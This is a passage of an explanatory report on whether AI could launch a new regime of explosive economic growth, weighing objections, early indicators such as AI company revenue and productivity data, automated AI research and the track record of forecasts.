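The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even the fast simulation, in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, underestimates how fast work will be automated, and predicts growth of at least 30% by then. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI companies' forecasts to the weight economists give weak links.

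Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. This describes well how scientists have used computers so far, but it is a much weaker prediction about AI, which could learn to choose hypotheses too. A task remains a weak link only if machines cannot do it or people do not let them.

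### Objections and replies

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why AI that can do most jobs might not lead to explosive growth. They call an objection unlikely to succeed if they give it a 10–33% chance of preventing explosive growth, and very unlikely if they give it 1–10%.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
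| Automation is slow | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental laws of physics limit output | 1–10% |

**Regulation** could limit AI's effect on growth. Training advanced AI takes large data centres, which governments can find and control. Governments could also require people to supervise AI in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the economic and military rewards would be too great for restrictions to hold everywhere, and that better software steadily reduces the computing power AI needs. England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers kept getting both out between the 1780s and the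 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans.

The English example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but rules about who may do a job within a country are easier to enforce. If such rules reserved a quarter of tasks for people, output would rise about eightfold in total at an elasticity of one third. Growth would then stay below 30% a year even if the whole rise came within ten years. Widespread safety worries could have the same effect, because companies would keep people in charge of important decisions.

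**Slow adoption.** A 10,000-fold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, means growth of only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that automation would take so long. The most cautious studies they cite suggest that training AI capable of full automation takes about ten billion times as much computation as training the first AI to have a noticeable effect on the economy. They think better hardware, better software and more spending would close even that gap within 30 to 40 years. Automating the last tasks matters most because it removes the final bottlenecks, so a steady pace of automation would produce slow growth first and very fast growth at the end.

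Jones and Tonetti find a similar pattern in the simulations where machines eventually do everything, but in the slower one, fast growth is more than 75 years away. The disagreement is mainly about when machines will be able to do the hardest jobs, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten, and economists can't settle that with growth models.

**Physical limits.** Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that the world's energy use could grow roughly a thousandfold before it equalled the energy in the sunlight that hits the Earth. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand a bit less than a hundredfold. These limits are too distant to prevent explosive growth from starting, but they could end it quickly. At 30% a year, output rises a hundredfold in under 18 years. If that output needed a hundred times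 as much urban land, growth would have to slow by then.

Construction could be a tighter constraint. Mines, power lines and chip factories take years to build, and the fastest sustained growth in a large country was China's, at around 10% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that China grew by close to 15% in its best single years, so explosive growth needs only twice that rate, and AI would help with the building. Growth that fast would still be unprecedented, and it would have to happen across the whole world at once.

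**Demand.** FAI argues that production has to end in goods that people want, and that even the very rich have only 24 hours a day to enjoy them. As some goods become cheap, people spend more of their money on services they value partly because a human provides them. Erdil and Besiroglu think this human appeal matters in perhaps 5–10% of present tasks. Output could still rise more than a thousandfold if the elasticity is about 0.7, but only 32- to 89-fold if it is one third. Most people are far from having everything they want, so weak demand is more likely to slow growth late in the process than to prevent it from starting.

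If the nine objections were independent, and the first five each had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and the rest a 5% chance each, the chance of explosive growth would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. AI good enough to get around one bottleneck would probably get around others, which makes it more likely that all the objections fail together. They estimate that if AI that can do people's jobs arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33–66%). The upper half of that estimate seems too high, because their case depends heavily on an elasticity at the top of the measured range.

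FAI expects a large but temporary acceleration in growth as AI raises productivity in one part of the economy after another. Its author finds it hard to imagine growth ever staying at 30% a year.

### A new regime or a one-time rise

Some of these outcomes meet only one of the two conditions for a new regime, which are much faster growth and a new source.

| Outcome | Effect on growth | Classification |
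|---|---|---|
| Automation continues at its past pace | 2.0% rises to 2.5% by 2075 | Present regime |
| Half of tasks become free within ten years and people keep the rest | 7–15 points faster for a decade, then back to normal | One-time rise |
| Machines do everything, but capital yields no more than now | About 3% | New source, but no transition |
| Machines do everything, and capital yields six times as much | About 45% | New regime |
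| Research by machines outruns the rising difficulty of finding ideas | Keeps accelerating until it reaches another limit | New regime once growth is many times faster |

Automating all but a few tasks can produce a one-time rise in output rather than a new growth regime. In one of Jones and Tonetti's examples, machines fully take over 95% of tasks but never do the rest. Output becomes 3.6 times as large, but growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%, which Jones and Tonetti assume is about 0.5% a year. If the same technology could also do those tasks, growth would be explosive.

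A one-time rise in output can still be as large as the growth during a past regime. Automating 95% of tasks raises output 89-fold if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one third and freed workers move to the remaining tasks. That is about six and a half doublings, nearly as many as in the whole farming era in Hanson's fit. If the rise took 20 years, growth would average about 25% a year, and its eventual end would matter little for most practical purposes.

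The roughly 10% odds of a new regime, based on counting past ones, do not cover smaller one-time rises, such as output quadrupling in a decade. History gives little reason to expect those either, since the closest example is 1950 to 1973, when the world economy tripled in 23 years.

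## How a transition would first show, and what has been measured

A new growth regime and a large one-time rise in output would look much the same at first, and world growth could still seem ordinary when either began. In Hanson's example of a transition that becomes noticeable in 2041, the new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. Hanson writes "6% over its previous rate", which could mean 6 percentage points or 6% of the old rate. On the second reading, growth would rise from 3% to only 3.2%, a change too small to notice.

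In this example, world growth in 2039 is almost the same as it would be if no transition were coming. A year of normal growth is therefore very weak evidence about growth a few years later.

### Watching small sectors

Hanson's models imply that a new growth mode should show up in some small part of the economy well before it affects the total, and that this part already grows at about the rate the whole economy will later reach. For example, people who lived on domesticated plants and animals seem to have multiplied exponentially for several thousand years before farming became the dominant mode.

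Suppose a sector makes up 0.1% of world output and doubles every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. World growth then rises with the sector's share.

| Years from the start | Sector's share of world output | World growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 5% | 8% |
| 8 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 43% | 45% |

If a sector doubled in size every year, world growth would still be below its 1950–1973 average after four years, but far above anything on record after eight. A slower transition would give more warning, since a sector growing by 30% a year would take about 20 years to grow from 0.1% to 10% of the world economy.

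This test gives many false alarms. Hanson points out that some processes are always growing much faster than the economy, and that they almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been improving for decades with a doubling time of one to two years, while the growth rate of the world economy had stayed the same.

### The revenue of AI companies

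AI is the obvious sector to watch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that companies building AI models already produce a noticeable fraction of the American software industry's output. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times its revenue a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at an annual rate of $100 billion by July.

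That is less than 0.1% of gross world product, a little below where the example in the table starts. Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. But 47% a quarter is still nearly a fivefold increase a year. If the two companies' combined revenue kept growing at that pace, it would pass a tenth of gross world product in about three and a half years. By around 2030, then, either their growth will have slowed a great deal or the world economy will look very different. (Revenue overstates what they add to output, because part of it pays suppliers and part replaces things that customers used to buy.)

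Capital Economics, a consultancy, expects a slowdown. One of its economists told CBS News (*Data centers are unpopular*, 2026) that current investment makes sense only if the major AI companies reach about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s, which he thinks is very unlikely. Starting from $100 billion, revenue would have to double every year to reach that level by late 2030.

### World growth at the end of 2026

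World growth has not accelerated. The IMF's forecast of 3.1% for 2026 is below the 2025 rate, with only a partial recovery in 2027.

These totals combine a boom and a slump. War in the Middle East has kept oil expensive, while spending on AI has raised growth in countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. An IMF official quoted in The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) said world growth would have dropped to 2.5% in 2026 if countries had not drawn down oil reserves, found other suppliers and cut demand. Thirty-two countries now account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in the IMF's April figures. The IMF describes growth as "being reallocated across countries", according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

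A steady world total could therefore hide the early stages of a transition. So far, though, the AI boom consists of demand for equipment. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) reports that the IMF says it "remains to be seen" whether faster productivity growth will follow, and that it calls medium-term prospects "lackluster". The IMF's forecasts also assume that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, so they aren't independent evidence that it will.

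American output grew by about 2.2% over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2026, which is not unusual. The third-quarter figures look more dramatic. Output grew at an annual rate of 4.3%, the fastest in three years, and business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). But quarterly rates vary a lot. The chart in Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 and a little over 2% in each of the next two.

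### Money spent on AI

Building a data centre counts as output, whether or not anyone later gets much use from it. This growth is therefore different from growth that comes from using AI, and only the second could sustain a new regime.

Even the first is hard to measure, mainly because of imports. If an American company buys a $1 million server from Taiwan, investment in the United States rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so American output doesn't change. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, also from the Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computing equipment, then adjust for trade. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their estimate that AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Without the 0.45 points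 subtracted for net imports of computers and parts alone, the contribution would have been well over one point.

Other estimates are lower. Capital Economics thinks AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025 and will add about the same in 2026. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth in the third quarter of 2026 as investment in computers and software added. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which uses more domestic labour and materials.

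Imports cancel out in gross world product, because a server made in Taiwan counts as output there. The largest cloud computing companies are on course to double their investment to about $800 billion in 2026, according to Capital Economics. The increase of roughly $400 billion is about 0.2% of gross world product, and some of it is unrelated to AI.

Growth also depends on how much spending rises from one year to the next, not on its level. Capital Economics expects these companies to spend a record $1 trillion in 2027, but the increase would be only half as large as in 2026, and so would the direct contribution to growth. *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that economists at the big Wall Street banks expect American growth to slip from 2.6% in 2026 to between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, partly for this reason.

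### Output gained by using AI

Gains from using AI should appear in productivity. American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 (The Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026).

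An improvement of 0.7 points a year is about half of what computing added in its best decade. But Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, too early for AI to be the main cause. They also conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far, though they expect it to be large eventually.

Soto and colleagues looked for AI's influence by comparing productivity growth across industries. Productivity has grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI, such as information and finance, than in less exposed ones such as construction. But each group's trend has stayed fairly constant, so the exposed industries may be ones where productivity always grew faster.

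This is puzzling because experiments consistently find that AI tools help people work faster. Soto and colleagues suggest that weak links partly explain it. A programmer who writes code in half the time may still wait a week for someone to approve it. Many companies also use AI very little. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed American executives and found that use was widespread but shallow, and that executives perceived larger productivity gains than they could measure.

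Labour's share of income is another possible sign, since it should fall if machines take over much more of the work. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0% in American business outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947. Over the previous year, hourly pay after inflation rose by 1.0%, about half as much as productivity. The decline in labour's share is consistent with machines taking over more work, but it started too early for AI to explain much of it. Labour's share was already well below its post-1950 average by 2023 on Jones and Tonetti's slightly different measure.

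According to Soto and colleagues, more convincing signs would be a growing productivity gap between industries exposed to AI and the rest, productivity gains that follow the investment, or a lasting change in employment among exposed workers. None has clearly appeared. With electricity, productivity gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, so their absence four years after ChatGPT is not strong evidence against AI.

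### Machines that do research

AI could affect research well before it affects the wider economy, and AI companies have the most experience using it for research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finish research work without help. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

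Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring a model's training, 35% when launching the training, and 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the improvement may come from better choices of task.

OpenAI said in September that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It also warned that, as agents take over the easier work, the tasks that are hard to automate fill more of each researcher's day and could hold back progress (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, 2026).

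So far, the effect on the pace of progress seems modest. The research group Epoch AI combines many AI tests into a single index, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since late 2024. On its own version of the index, OpenAI measures a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. That is about 17% faster, while agents' working time per researcher has risen 11-fold. This comparison is rough. Most of the increase in agents' work came during 2026, and its results may not have reached finished models yet.

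Independent tests show where agents fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

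*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a harder test, run by a team led from Princeton. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor data, and they left more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, but the weaknesses resemble those Epoch found.

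AI agents do much better on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. If progress continues mainly on such tasks, choosing questions and judging results will still limit the pace of research.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AI's abilities vary much more than forecasts of growth. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI development, moved its forecasts much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), mainly because it estimates that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

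| Forecaster | Event | Expected date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | World growth of 3.4% | 2027 |
| Wall Street economists | US growth of 1.9–2.5% | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median) |
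| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 (median) |

Part of the gap of more than 20 years comes from differences between the questions. The institute's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one difficult profession could delay it for years. Its respondents also answered in April and May, before several of 2026's largest advances. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. But these differences can't explain all of the gap, because the project gives a substantial chance of an even more demanding milestone before 2028.

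The growth forecasts for 2027 are consistent with even the fastest of these timelines, because AI that became able to replace leading researchers at the end of 2027 would come too late to affect that year's output.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the transformation will go only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. If they are right, AI could reach the AI Futures Project's milestones on schedule and still not multiply world growth for a long time.

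The slow spread of steam and electricity supports their argument, as does the shallow use that Baslandze and colleagues found. The argument is weaker for research inside AI companies, which can reorganise around a new tool much faster than hospitals or courts can. Within a year, OpenAI's researchers went from light use of agents to a median of about $2,400 worth per researcher per day. Rapid progress in AI laboratories could easily coincide with slow change elsewhere.

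### How cautious forecasts have fared

The single-regime argument uses the outside view, which means predicting from how similar cases turned out and ignoring most details of the present one. Hanson applied the same approach to AI in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several.

Hanson reasoned that most innovation comes in many small steps, so AI was unlikely to advance in one great leap. Earlier waves of excitement, such as those in the 1960s and 1990s, had also rested on impressive demonstrations, and he saw no sign that the latest wave was different. If the average wait were two centuries, a constant chance of arrival would be half a percent a year. He thought even that overstated the chance of an early arrival, because researchers could tell that they were not close.

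Seven years later, AI still can't do everything that people can, so the forecast could still be right, but it looks far too long. The superforecasters' median date of 2047 is only 28 years after the interview, although their milestone leaves out physical work. The claim that this boom was like the others looks even weaker, since AI now solves famous mathematical problems and does a growing share of the work in the companies that build it.

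Hanson was more accurate in predicting that progress would come in small steps. Epoch's index has risen fairly steadily, and much of the progress has come from many improvements in computing, data and methods, although these came much faster than he expected.

His two outside views also conflict. He expected a new growth mode within a century or so based on past ones, but the record of AI research led him to expect its most likely cause to arrive later than that. The answer depended on which past cases he treated as similar, much as the odds of a new regime depend on whether one counts years or doublings.

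Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had expected too little, as Hanson had. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most, AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd expected faster progress than most, but he still predicted that models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

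Eighteen months is a short record, and errors made during the same boom are not independent. Still, these errors are a good reason to distrust long timelines based mainly on past rates of AI progress.

Cautious forecasts of economic growth have been much more accurate. A 2019 forecast that the world economy would still be growing by 3% to 3.5% a year in the mid-2020s would have been right, whereas Roodman's hyperbolic curve implied much faster growth. Progress in AI has not yet sped up world growth. But in Hanson's illustration, a forecast of steady growth would also be right in every year before the transition, so its success up to 2026 is only weak evidence about the 2030s.
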